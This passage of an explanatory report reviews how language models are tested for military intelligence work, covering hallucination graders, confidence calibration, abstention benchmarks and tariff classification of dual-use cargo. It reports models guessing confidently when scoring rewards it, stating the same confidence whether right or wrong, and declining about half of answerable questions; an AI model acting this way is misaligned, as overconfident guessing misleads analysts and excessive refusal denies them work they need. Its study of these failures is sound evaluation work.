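*PerHalluEval* (Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error in Persian, a language that analysts working on Iran have to read. The researchers took 4,000 news articles with correct summaries, had three models each write a false version of each summary, and kept the one that GPT-4o rated most plausible. Three people checked each item, and the final set held 3,917 of them. Twelve models then had to label each summary as right or wrong, given the article. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite caught 99.1% of the false summaries but accepted only 65.5% of the true ones. It often labeled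 summaries as wrong even when they were right, so the first figure alone overstates how well it tells true summaries from false ones.

Models did much worse at the same kind of task without the source. When Hosseini and colleagues had them judge short answers to questions instead of summaries, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 81.3% of the false answers but accepted only 47.1% of the true ones. Dorna2, a model adapted for Persian, accepted 96.7% of the true answers but caught only 4.4% of the false ones. These are older models, and Persian is harder for most of them than English, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how current models perform in English. The trade-off between catching false statements and accepting true ones persists, as the validation of the FACTS graders shows.

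Cheng and colleagues compared possible graders with human raters on 320 answers. The human raters judged 252 of these fully supported by the document and the other 68 not fully supported. The table's counts for this test are calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Grader and test | Unfaithful texts caught | Faithful texts wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Cheng and colleagues | 46 of 68 (68%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |
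| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Cheng and colleagues | 33 of 68 (49%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the earlier instructions, Cheng and colleagues | 10 of 68 (15%) | 3 of 252 (1%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Hosseini and colleagues | 99.1% | 34.5% |
| Dorna, Hosseini and colleagues | 95.3% | 4.2% |

FACTS now uses GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as graders, and more than half of the answers that each rejected were faithful. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a grader in the first version of FACTS, agreed with the human raters more often than either, on 81% of answers, because it accepted nearly all of them. A grader that accepted every answer would have scored 79%, so overall accuracy is misleading here, as it is for rare illicit cargo.

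The false summaries in the Persian test may have been easier to catch because models wrote them to be wrong. Invented claims in a summary meant to be accurate are probably subtler, and the FACTS figures are the better guide to those.

The effect on a published rate is easy to calculate. If a share p of summaries is really unfaithful, and the grader catches a share s of those and wrongly rejects a share f of the faithful ones, then

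reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

With the error rates of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a model that is unfaithful in 5% of its summaries would appear to be unfaithful in about 38%. A tester who knows s and f can reverse the calculation:

p = (reported rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

Applied to FACTS, the formula suggests that a model that never invented anything would still score only about 78%, because the two graders would reject some of its faithful answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 74.2%, would then be close to the maximum. But the same formula gives about 42% to a model that invents something in every answer, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored below that, at 36.2% and 29.3%. Disqualified answers may explain part of the difference. Any remaining difference must come from the graders' error rates varying between models, in which case no single correction works for the whole table.

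Changing the graders can also make models appear to get better or worse. When FACTS Grounding first appeared, the highest score was 83.6%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A year later, the best score was more than nine points lower. Much of this apparent decline could come from stricter grading, since the first version's three graders would have passed about 86% of the 320 human-rated answers, while the current two would have passed 70%.

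Google uses graders from two companies because models tend to favour their own output. Models from those two companies still took the top four places. They may have been the best models, and two others from the same companies, o3 and GPT-5.1, did poorly, which counts against simple favouritism. Using a grader from a company with no model in the ranking would remove the doubt.

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues, who include Vectara staff, cite the limits of existing detectors and propose a grader guided by examples that people have labelled. For a military test, people need to check a random sample of the grader's decisions on the agency's own documents, including summaries that it accepted. Without that sample, s and f are unknown, and the true rate could be very different from a reported 5%.

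### HemingwAI

Defence contractors have turned the same method into tools that check each answer as the user receives it. *HemingwAI* (Adams and Banerjee, 2026) describes one such tool, built by ASRC Federal and presented at a Naval Postgraduate School symposium on defence acquisition. The tool works with any language model and can run on a network with no outside connection.

HemingwAI breaks an answer into three-part claims, such as "ship – carries – pump parts". It searches a database of trusted documents for passages that bear on each claim and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Coloured highlights in the answer link each claim to its source page. The tool also computes a "confidence score", the share of claims that it could verify. In one example, it verified 18 of 22 claims and displayed 81.8%.

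The 82% figure means that four claims have no confirmed source, and one of them could be the claim that matters. It is not the probability that the answer is right. Checking whether stated confidence matches the actual frequency of errors requires separate tests.

HemingwAI's developers tested its error detection on HaluBench, a public set of about 15,000 questions with answers that people have marked as hallucinated or not. On random samples of 100, they compared it with Llama 3.2, a model from 2024, which was asked directly whether each answer was hallucinated. HemingwAI did 11 to 21% better. It did better in every sample, which is some evidence that checking claims against passages helps.

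But this result is weak evidence that the tool is good enough for military use. In a test of 100 items, a detector with a true accuracy of 70% can score anywhere from about 61% to 79% by chance, and the developers could have used the other 14,900 items. Llama 3.2 was also a weak model to compare against by 2026. Adams and Banerjee describe loading the reference passages into HemingwAI, but they do not mention giving them to Llama. If Llama had to judge the answers from memory, part of HemingwAI's gain came from having the source.

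In the expert pilot, which was closer to real work, ASRC Federal's own specialists questioned the system about openly available Army manuals, each several hundred pages long, and reported "strong alignment" with their own judgment. During a live demonstration, the underlying model expanded the abbreviation PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". HemingwAI marked this as a contradiction and cited the paragraph with the correct term, "Priority Intelligence Requirements". The specialists found references to whole manuals of little use, and the developers added links to exact pages.

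The links may be the most valuable part, because they shorten the check that nobody made in time in the ship case. But Adams and Banerjee do not report how many questions the pilot included or how many errors the tool missed or wrongly flagged, and the specialists worked for the company that built it. Army manuals are also an easy source, since an approved manual is by definition right about its own terminology. HemingwAI would mark a claim taken from a manifest or an intercept as verified even if the manifest was false or the intercepted message was a boast or a joke.

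### Primer's figure of 0.1%

Primer, another supplier to the US military, claimed in 2024 that its product RAG-V reduces the error rate of language models to 0.1% by adding a final step that checks the answer against its sources. The claim appears in a sponsored post on Breaking Defense, *For artificial intelligence to be mission-critical, it must hallucinate less*, which puts the error rate of leading models at 5 to 10% even when they answer from retrieved documents.

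The idea is sound and broadly the same as the one behind HemingwAI, but the post gives no support for the 0.1% error rate. It does not identify the model, documents or questions, or give the sample size or grading method. It also does not specify whether the rate is per answer or per claim, although a Primer executive's remark about an error "one out of every 10 times you ask it a question" suggests it is per answer. If it were per claim, about 2% of twenty-claim summaries would still contain an error.

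To be 95% confident that a system's error rate is no higher than 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 answers, even if they found no errors in them. People would have to grade all or a large share of those answers, because an automated grader that misses a third of the invented statements would understate the rate. If Primer had used the same check to remove errors and to count those that remained, the count would have left out every error the check missed.

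To cut the error rate from 5 or 10% to 0.1%, the check has to remove 98 to 99% of errors. In Google's comparison a year later, GPT-5 caught 68% of the unfaithful answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite caught 99% on the Persian summaries but also rejected a third of the true ones. Primer's figure could therefore be accurate for an easy set of questions, or for a system that discards much correct material. Before giving the figure any weight, a buyer would need to know how many errors the check misses and how much correct material it rejects, both measured on the buyer's own documents.

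### The line that is missing

A checker that deletes everything it can't confirm makes a summary more faithful but less complete. Suppose a manifest has 300 lines, and line 212 lists a valve that needs an export licence. The summary "machinery and spare parts for several industrial buyers" would pass every check described so far because it contains no unsupported claim, but it would be useless to an analyst looking for that valve.

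The hallucination leaderboards barely measure whether a summary leaves out important information. Vectara limits summaries to 20% of the original length, so a model has to leave out most of each article, and Vectara reports how long the summaries are but not whether they kept the important parts. Google goes a little further by disqualifying answers that avoid the question. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell and the model writes only that the company "faced challenges", the answer counts as wrong even if the source supports it. This stops models from scoring well by being vague, but a detailed summary that omits one vital line would probably still pass.

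In a better method, people list the relevant facts for each question in advance and mark some as essential. Cheng and colleagues use this method in a different part of FACTS, which tests answers to questions about images, but the scoring would work equally well for text. An automated grader checks how many of the essential facts the answer includes and, separately, whether the answer contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge. For a photograph of a Mexican locomotive, the essential facts were its identity and the year it was introduced, 1949. An answer that named the locomotive but gave other dates included half of them.

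Scoring coverage and avoidance of contradictions separately shows a trade-off between them. Gemini 3 Pro passed on coverage in 68.4% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 57.3%. GPT-5 passed on coverage less often (59.9%) but avoided contradictions more often (64.7%). Which model ranked higher would therefore have depended on whether a test measured only completeness or only faithfulness. Only 46.1% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers and 44.1% of GPT-5's passed both checks.

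Graders make mistakes about completeness too. When Cheng and colleagues compared their grader with human raters, it flagged 83% of the answers the raters considered incomplete, but also 36% of those they considered complete enough. An answer needed only about half of the essential facts to count as complete in that comparison, which is far too lenient for a cargo report. HemingwAI uses a small language model to rate each answer's completeness, but Adams and Banerjee publish no figures on how well its ratings match experts' ratings.

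An average is also the wrong measure when one fact matters more than the others. A summary that includes nine of ten essential facts scores 90%, even if the missing one is the licensed valve. Which facts are essential depends on the reader. A port official needs the total weight and any dangerous goods, while an analyst who tracks weapons programmes needs the valve and its buyer. Testers can agree with the analysts on a few items that a summary must include to pass. They can then plant one such item at different places in long, otherwise ordinary manifests and count how often the summary includes it. To be 95% confident that a model omits the item less than 5% of the time, they would need it to be included for 59 manifests in a row.

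## Whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted

A summary would be safer to use if the model marked its doubtful claims, and most models will do this on request. If an analyst asks for a confidence level on the claim that a carton holds pump parts, the model may give a percentage, such as "90%", or a probability word, such as "likely", as intelligence reports do. An accurate model can still give misleading percentages, so testers have to check them separately from the model's accuracy.

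### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the statements it makes with 90% confidence should be true. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that to measure calibration, a tester needs only the model's confidence in each statement and a judgment of whether the statement was correct.

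The expected calibration error (ECE) compares the two in groups. The tester sorts the statements into bins by stated confidence, such as 80 to 90%, and measures the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of true statements. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of statements in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ ÷ N) × |share trueₘ − average confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of statements in bin m and N is the total. The Brier score works on single statements instead. If pᵢ is the stated confidence and yᵢ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, then

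Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Zero is perfect on both measures.

Suppose a model makes 100 statements about cargo, all at 90% confidence, and 70 of them are true. The expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, is 20 percentage points. Each true statement adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, which gives an average score of 0.25. A model that stated 50% every time would have scored the same, so by this measure the 90% figures were no more useful. If the model had stated 70% every time, the ECE would have been zero, but the Brier score would still have been 0.21 because the model did not distinguish the true statements from the false ones.

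The ECE depends on how the tester chooses the bins. Suppose a model makes equal numbers of statements at 82% and 98% confidence, and is right in 92% of the first group and 88% of the second. If a single bin covers 80 to 100%, average confidence and average accuracy are both 90%, so the ECE shows no gap. The Brier score needs no bins, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually estimates.

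### Why calibration is not enough

In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 ships carried illicit components. A model that states a 0.1% chance of guilt for every ship is perfectly calibrated, but it gives a boarding party no reason to choose one ship over another. Its Brier score is about 0.0010, close to the perfect score of 0. The tool that flagged nine of the ten guilty ships and about 100 innocent ones would score about 0.0009 if its stated percentages were also calibrated. The Brier score barely distinguishes the two because nearly all ships are innocent.

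A third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that always states the same figure gets 0.5. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and state its odds for each. The AUROC was 0.714 on the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, so the forecasts were informative about which ones the model would settle. However, AUROC depends only on the order of the figures, so a model that overstates all its chances by the same amount gets the same result as one that states them accurately.

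Calibration also depends on the base rate. If half the test ships are guilty, a model might learn to state 90% confidence in guilt for a certain pattern of evidence. In a region where one ship in 1,000 is guilty, the same pattern implies only about a 0.9% chance of guilt. A supplier's calibration figure is useful to a navy only if the test cases resembled the navy's traffic.

### Four sources of a confidence figure

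A program can multiply the model's probabilities for the tokens in a sentence into a single figure with almost no extra computation. Long sentences get low figures simply because they have more tokens. For example, 20 tokens at 95% each give only 36%. Testers therefore often use the average per token (the geometric mean), which is 95% in this example.

A confidence score based on token probabilities measures how probable the wording was. "Steel pump parts" and "pump parts made of steel" mean the same thing, but the model splits probability between them, and a model that has misread a weight may give the wrong digits a probability near 100%. Many commercial suppliers also withhold token probabilities. Models are usually well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that later training to follow instructions and please human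 raters makes calibration worse even when accuracy improves. The standard example is GPT-4, a model from 2023, and developers have published little about calibration in newer models.

Asking a model how confident it is takes only a few extra words and works with any model. But the reply is also generated text, and it changes with the phrasing of the question. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's. An analyst who asks "are you sure?" in the same conversation is therefore asking when this bias is strongest. Pasting the claim into a new conversation may reduce the bias but may not remove it.

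**Agreement across repeated runs.** Since a program picks each token partly at random, the same question can produce different answers. A tester can ask the question several times and use the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. Ten runs take about ten times as much computation as one.

In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4 Turbo, which military materials would benefit from summaries. It suggested manuals, operational reports and intelligence briefings. When they repeated the conversation on another day, it added after-action reviews and virtual-reality simulations. They regarded this inconsistency as a major concern for military use. But their question has many reasonable answers, so the change doesn't show that either list was wrong. Agreement between repeated answers is informative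 mainly when a question has a single right answer, such as the weight of a container.

**Semantic entropy.** Exact matching fails when runs express one answer in different words. Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, usually with the help of a model, and then measures how widely they scatter. In its simplest form, with p(c) as the share of runs in group c, the formula is

H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

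Ten runs that all mean "pump parts" give an entropy of 0. An even split between pump parts and centrifuge rotors gives 1, and ten answers with different meanings give about 3.3. The method requires repeated runs and comparisons between the answers, up to 45 pairs for ten answers. Mistakes by the grouping model also affect the result. If it treats "pump parts" and "parts suitable for enrichment pumps" as the same, the entropy won't reflect the disagreement that matters most. For a full report, the tester has to repeat the procedure for each claim. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider grouping by meaning a starting point, and there is still no standard way to define confidence for free text.

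### When the model repeats its error

Every method that relies on repeated runs assumes that wrong answers vary. Sometimes they do. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times. The model gave three different dates, all wrong, so any check for agreement would have flagged them. But when they asked it how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, although the right answer is 1. With only two different wrong answers, many pairs of runs would have agreed.

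In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a two-run check on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise it abstained (declined to answer). The shares of wrong answers below were calculated by subtraction from the published scores.

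| Model | Right, one run | Right, with check | Wrong, one run | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three models but only a third for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus had already declined about a third of the questions in a single run, which probably filtered out many of the guesses a second run would have exposed. Of the answers that passed the check, 13% were still wrong for Gemini 3 Pro and 37% for Opus. Some of these errors may have passed because the model misjudged the consistency of its own answers. The check also reduced each model's right answers by 3 to 13 points and required about three model calls instead of one.

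These models are no longer the newest, and the questions tested general knowledge rather than supplied documents, but the weakness applies at least as much to documents. If a scanner misreads 1,250 kg as 7,250 kg, every run will repeat the wrong figure, the token probabilities will be high and the semantic entropy will be zero. Using different models wouldn't help, because they would all receive the same scan. In the case of the Chinese ship, asking the model again might have exposed a claim it had invented at random, but it wouldn't have shown that an intercept was misleading.

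### Why tests reward guessing

In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues blame much of language models' guessing on right-or-wrong scoring, which is widespread. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but such an admission may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

On a set of 4,326 questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini often declined to answer the same questions and made far fewer errors. o4-mini still scored slightly higher on accuracy, so a developer who chose between the two by accuracy would pick the one that misleads its users more often.

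The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model so in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points, where t is the confidence that the user requires. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and declining to answer scores 0, where t is the stated confidence threshold. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering raises its expected score only when p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) > 0. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model therefore gains by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at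 90%.

Officials can also use the rule to set the confidence threshold from the harm a false report would do. If they judge that a false report of nuclear components does 99 times as much harm as a true one does good, the penalty is 99, and the model should make the claim only when its confidence is above 99%. Otherwise, it should report that the evidence is too weak and forward the manifest line.

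The 2026 experiment included this rule. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so the models did adjust to the penalty, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no two-run check, all four models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* scored below zero, worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question.

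### Objections to the guessing argument

Some researchers think hallucination has a more fundamental cause than how models are scored. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, so users can only manage and disclose errors. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it had a fixed database of answers and a calculator, and responded "I don't know" to everything else. Both claims can hold, because the proof does not apply to a system that declines to answer. Such a system would be less useful to an analyst, who needs answers about ships that no database lists.

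Human raters' preference for agreeable answers may also make a model's stated confidence unreliable, and new scoring rules for public tests will not change that preference. Test scoring and rater preference probably both contribute, but nobody has measured how much each does.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their scheme. Users rarely state a confidence threshold in ordinary questions, so a model that behaves well under an explicit penalty may still guess without one. The scheme scores answers only as right, wrong or declined, regardless of how serious an error is. It also suits single questions better than long reports, in which some claims deserve more confidence than others.

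Training models to follow a confidence threshold has proved hard too. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier method failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds, and proposes a new method intended to do so.

A model can also decline to answer too often. In the general-knowledge tests reported in *KGHaluBench* (2026), the 2025 models GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions. If a tool declines this often when analysts ask about their manifests, they will soon stop consulting it or will press it until it guesses.

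### Results for recent models

Buyers usually won't find published calibration results for a model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every report gave results on dozens of tests, but none included calibration. The researchers describe their review as an illustration rather than a complete survey.

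The independent benchmark *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models three times each and asked for a percentage confidence with every answer. The questions covered physical puzzles, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random and always stating 25%. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was among Google's newest models.

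One volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, so the best models did about as well as a careful person. They also correctly stated about 25% confidence on the unknowable questions. This is the most encouraging result available, but multiple choice makes it easier to achieve. A model that knows nothing can default to the odds of a random guess, which it can't do for an open question such as "what is in this container?"

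Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a preprint from the company Toryx, Sánchez (2026) tested models on questions about charts and tables. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tied for best on ConfidenceBench, was overconfident: its stated confidence averaged 98%, but it got 84% of answers right. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, with an average of 89% and 97% right. Gemini unexpectedly did worse on one-step questions than on two-step ones, which may point to a problem with answer formats or grading. The test also had only 34 underlying questions.

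Sánchez's main test resembles intelligence work more closely. Six models searched a folder of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, first with only the relevant documents and then with many irrelevant ones added. The additions cut accuracy by 4 points (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 18 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro). On questions that required five linked look-ups, accuracy in the full folder ranged from 38 to 71%. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. If that holds for manifests, their stated confidence is useless for deciding which claims to recheck. But the evidence is thin, because only seven questions required five look-ups and Sánchez's own audit found that several conclusions depended on a lenient automated grader.

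*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, on hard mathematics problems, the accuracy of most leading non-OpenAI models hardly varied with their stated confidence. Stated confidence was a much better guide to accuracy in models trained specifically to report it, which suggests that developers can make it more reliable.

### Do models know when to decline?

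The largest public test of abstention is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), run by the company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and engineering. Models get no documents or search tools and are told that declining is better than a wrong answer. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1 point, and a model improves its expected score by answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

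In November 2025, the best score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. Only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would have received for declining every question. Scores have since risen quickly. In the September 2026 results, GPT-6 Astra leads with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 43.

Most of this gain seems to come from greater knowledge rather than greater restraint. The published figures imply the following shares of wrong answers:

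| Model | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | about 31% | about 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57% | about 37% | about 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 67% | about 24% | about 73% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus, but when it lacks the right answer, it is more likely to give a wrong one than to decline. This may be partly because the questions it still misses are the most deceptive. The last column is also a poor guide by itself. Its lowest rate, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have declined nearly every question it didn't know the answer to.

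A threshold of 50% is far too low for a report that might lead to a ship being boarded. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, the same answers from Claude Fable 5.1 would score about −149 instead of 43. The model might decline to answer more often if the question included that penalty, but the 2026 experiment with older models suggests it would not decline often enough.

Since AA-Omniscience tests memory, an agency would need its own test for a tool that reads documents. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) proposes questions about invented things, events after the model's training, and material the tester has withheld. For cargo data, a tester can ask for the weight of a container that the manifest does not list, or remove the page that names the buyer and ask who the buyer is. Mixing these with answerable questions shows whether the model declines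 the unanswerable ones and answers the rest.

Before analysts rely on claims that a model marks "99%", testers would need to check about 300 of them against ground truth, not just against the manifest, and find no errors. They could then be 95% confident that at least 99% of such claims are correct.

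## Reading cargo records: tariff codes, export controls and vague manifests

An analyst who asks a model about cargo often needs a fact that the cargo records don't contain. A bill of lading is the carrier's receipt for one shipment. It lists the shipper, the consignee (the party due to receive the goods), the ports, the number of packages, their weight and a short description of the contents. The manifest lists these details for the whole ship. The US rule *Inward foreign manifest; production on demand; contents and form* (eCFR) requires the master of every arriving ship that has to make a customs entry to carry a manifest. Its main part, the cargo declaration, must list all the foreign cargo on board, according to the Federal Register (2002). The Chinese ship in the CNN report was in the Middle East, so other countries' rules probably governed its papers.

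When the shipper packs and seals a container, the carrier usually hasn't seen the contents. US rules published by GovInfo let the carrier mark the quantity and description as the "shipper's load and count" and state that it has no reason to suspect an error. The description, which matters most to an intelligence analyst, is therefore often the shipper's unchecked statement.

A cargo description may also be too vague to use. In April 2024, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) introduced nationwide warnings about descriptions such as "gift", "accessories" and "parts", as set out in its *Announcement of Vague Merchandise Description Cargo Messages*. In a related notice, CBP said the firm filing the customs entry must show on request how it chose a tariff code for goods with a vague description. The shipping line Ocean Network Express advised customers in 2025 to write "computers" or "DVD players"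 instead of "electronic goods". A description that names the product can still omit technical details. "Aluminium tubes", for example, does not specify the strength of the metal.

### From chapter to national digits

Customs authorities in most of the world classify goods by Harmonized System (HS) code. The first two digits of a code give the chapter, the first four the heading and the first six the subheading. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction*, count 96 chapters, 1,228 headings and 5,612 subheadings. Countries then add their own digits, and US codes have ten in total.

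Chapter 76, for example, covers aluminium, heading 7604 covers bars, rods and profiles, and subheading 7604.21 covers hollow profiles made of alloy. In a list from the US International Trade Administration, the last two digits separate heat-treatable industrial alloys (7604.21.0010), which include the strongest ones, from the rest (7604.21.0090). The US Census Bureau's export schedule has one code, 7604.21.0000, for both. A very strong alloy and an ordinary one therefore share the six international digits, and on a US export declaration all ten digits can be the same.

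The tariff system has rules about which property of a product determines its code, so matching words is not enough. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) give the example of plastic filament for a 3D printer in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*. A classifier who looks only at the material will choose the code for that plastic in raw form, but the rules put filament thicker than 1 mm under a heading for its shape. Other rules cover whether a component is classified with its parent machine or under its own heading.

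### Why a code can't clear a dual-use item

Governments control exports of dual-use items, which have both civil and weapons uses, mainly by technical specification. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, lists aluminium alloy tubes if their outside diameter is more than 75 mm and the alloy is capable of a tensile strength of at least 460 megapascals at 20 °C. Such tubes can be made into rotors for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The entry doesn't cover a 74 mm tube of the same alloy, but a manifest might describe both as "aluminium tubes".

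Export controls on electronics can also depend on details that customs codes leave out. An EU table published by the Czech Customs Administration (2025) lists export restrictions on Russia beside the nearest customs codes. One restriction applies to microprocessors with a clock rate above 25 MHz, among other criteria, but the customs text beside it names only the type of circuit. An earlier version of the US Commerce Control List, in the Code of Federal Regulations (*15 C.F.R. Part 774*), includes reactor pressure tubes only if they operate above 5.1 megapascals. Some entries in the current list (eCFR, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 774*) depend on whether the maker "specially designed" the item for a controlled use, and determining that can require knowing the item's design history.

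Zhang and colleagues list dual-use controls among the measures that depend on the tariff code. However, EU sanctions guidance on the Slovenian government's website warns exporters that an item may be restricted even if the sanctions lists don't mention its tariff code. Officials can use the code to help decide which shipments to examine first, but not to conclude that a shipment is harmless.

Looking at the goods may not show whether controls apply either. Most metal alloys look alike, according to a guide for enforcement staff on the website of the Serbian Customs Administration (2020). Even when the paperwork names the alloy correctly, officers often can't tell whether it is controlled, because alloys go by many names and the control texts seldom use any of them.

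### One manifest line, worked through

Suppose a manifest contains the line "machine parts, aluminium tubes, 24 cases, 3,600 kg". A classifier would have to answer these questions:

| Question | Does the manifest settle it? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How many cases are there, and what do they weigh? | Only as the shipper's claim | Counting and weighing them |
| Are the goods plain tubes or finished parts of a machine? | No, the line says both | A drawing or data sheet |
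| Is the metal an alloy, and which one? | No | The metal producer's test certificate, or an alloy analyser |
| Is the outside diameter more than 75 mm? | No | A data sheet or a measurement |
| Can the alloy reach 460 megapascals? | No | The test certificate or a laboratory test |
| What machine are the parts for, and who will use it? | No, and the consignee may be only a freight agent | A check on the shipper and the buyer |
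| Do the cases hold what the line says? | No | An inspection |

Whether a tube is plain stock or a part made for a particular machine can alone change its tariff chapter. Plain aluminium alloy tubes belong in subheading 7608.20, while parts made for a particular machine often belong in chapter 84. Parts for machines that separate isotopes, such as enrichment centrifuges, have their own subheading, 8401.20. A correct declaration of finished centrifuge parts would therefore be easy to spot, so a smuggler has a strong reason to declare them as plain tubes.

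The weight does not indicate the alloy's strength, because strong and ordinary aluminium alloys have nearly the same density (about 2.8 and 2.7 grams per cubic centimetre). A good summary of this line would list the open questions and say that the data sheet is needed. "Possible centrifuge components" would be a bad summary even though it is consistent with the line, and so would "ordinary machine parts".

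### How well models find the tariff code

Most published tests set an easier task, in which the model assigns a tariff code to a product from its description. *HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models, as well as agents (models that can use tools such as web search), on 632 products from a large online marketplace. Each product came with a title, a list of attributes, a price and a photograph. Two specialists coded every product to ten digits, and a senior specialist settled their disagreements. The best agent, built on GPT-5, got all ten digits right for 46.8% of the products. The paper puts the accuracy of experienced human experts at 95.0%.

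*ATLAS* (Yuvraj and Devarakonda, 2025) tested language models on rulings in which US customs had told importers which tariff code applied to their product. Yuvraj and Devarakonda collected 18,731 rulings, kept 200 for the test and used most of the others to retrain an open model, Llama 3.3. The retrained model got all ten digits of the code right in 40% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 25%. On the first six digits alone, the retrained model got 115 products right and GPT-5 got 111, a difference that could easily be chance. Yuvraj and Devarakonda gave no human baseline, and their company offers a tariff tool.

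| System | Test material | Chapter (2 digits) | Heading (4) | Subheading (6) | All 10 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone, with photographs | 632 marketplace products | 82.1% | 70.9% | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5 agent, with photographs | 632 marketplace products | 82.1% | 72.1% | 62.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3.6-plus in fixed steps (2026) | 632 marketplace products | not reported | 75.0% | 64.2% | not tested |
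| GPT-5 | 200 US rulings | not reported | not reported | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| Retrained Llama 3.3 | 200 US rulings | not reported | not reported | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| Best small model, retrained (2026) | Busan container records | 90.5% | 83.4% | 71.6% | not tested |

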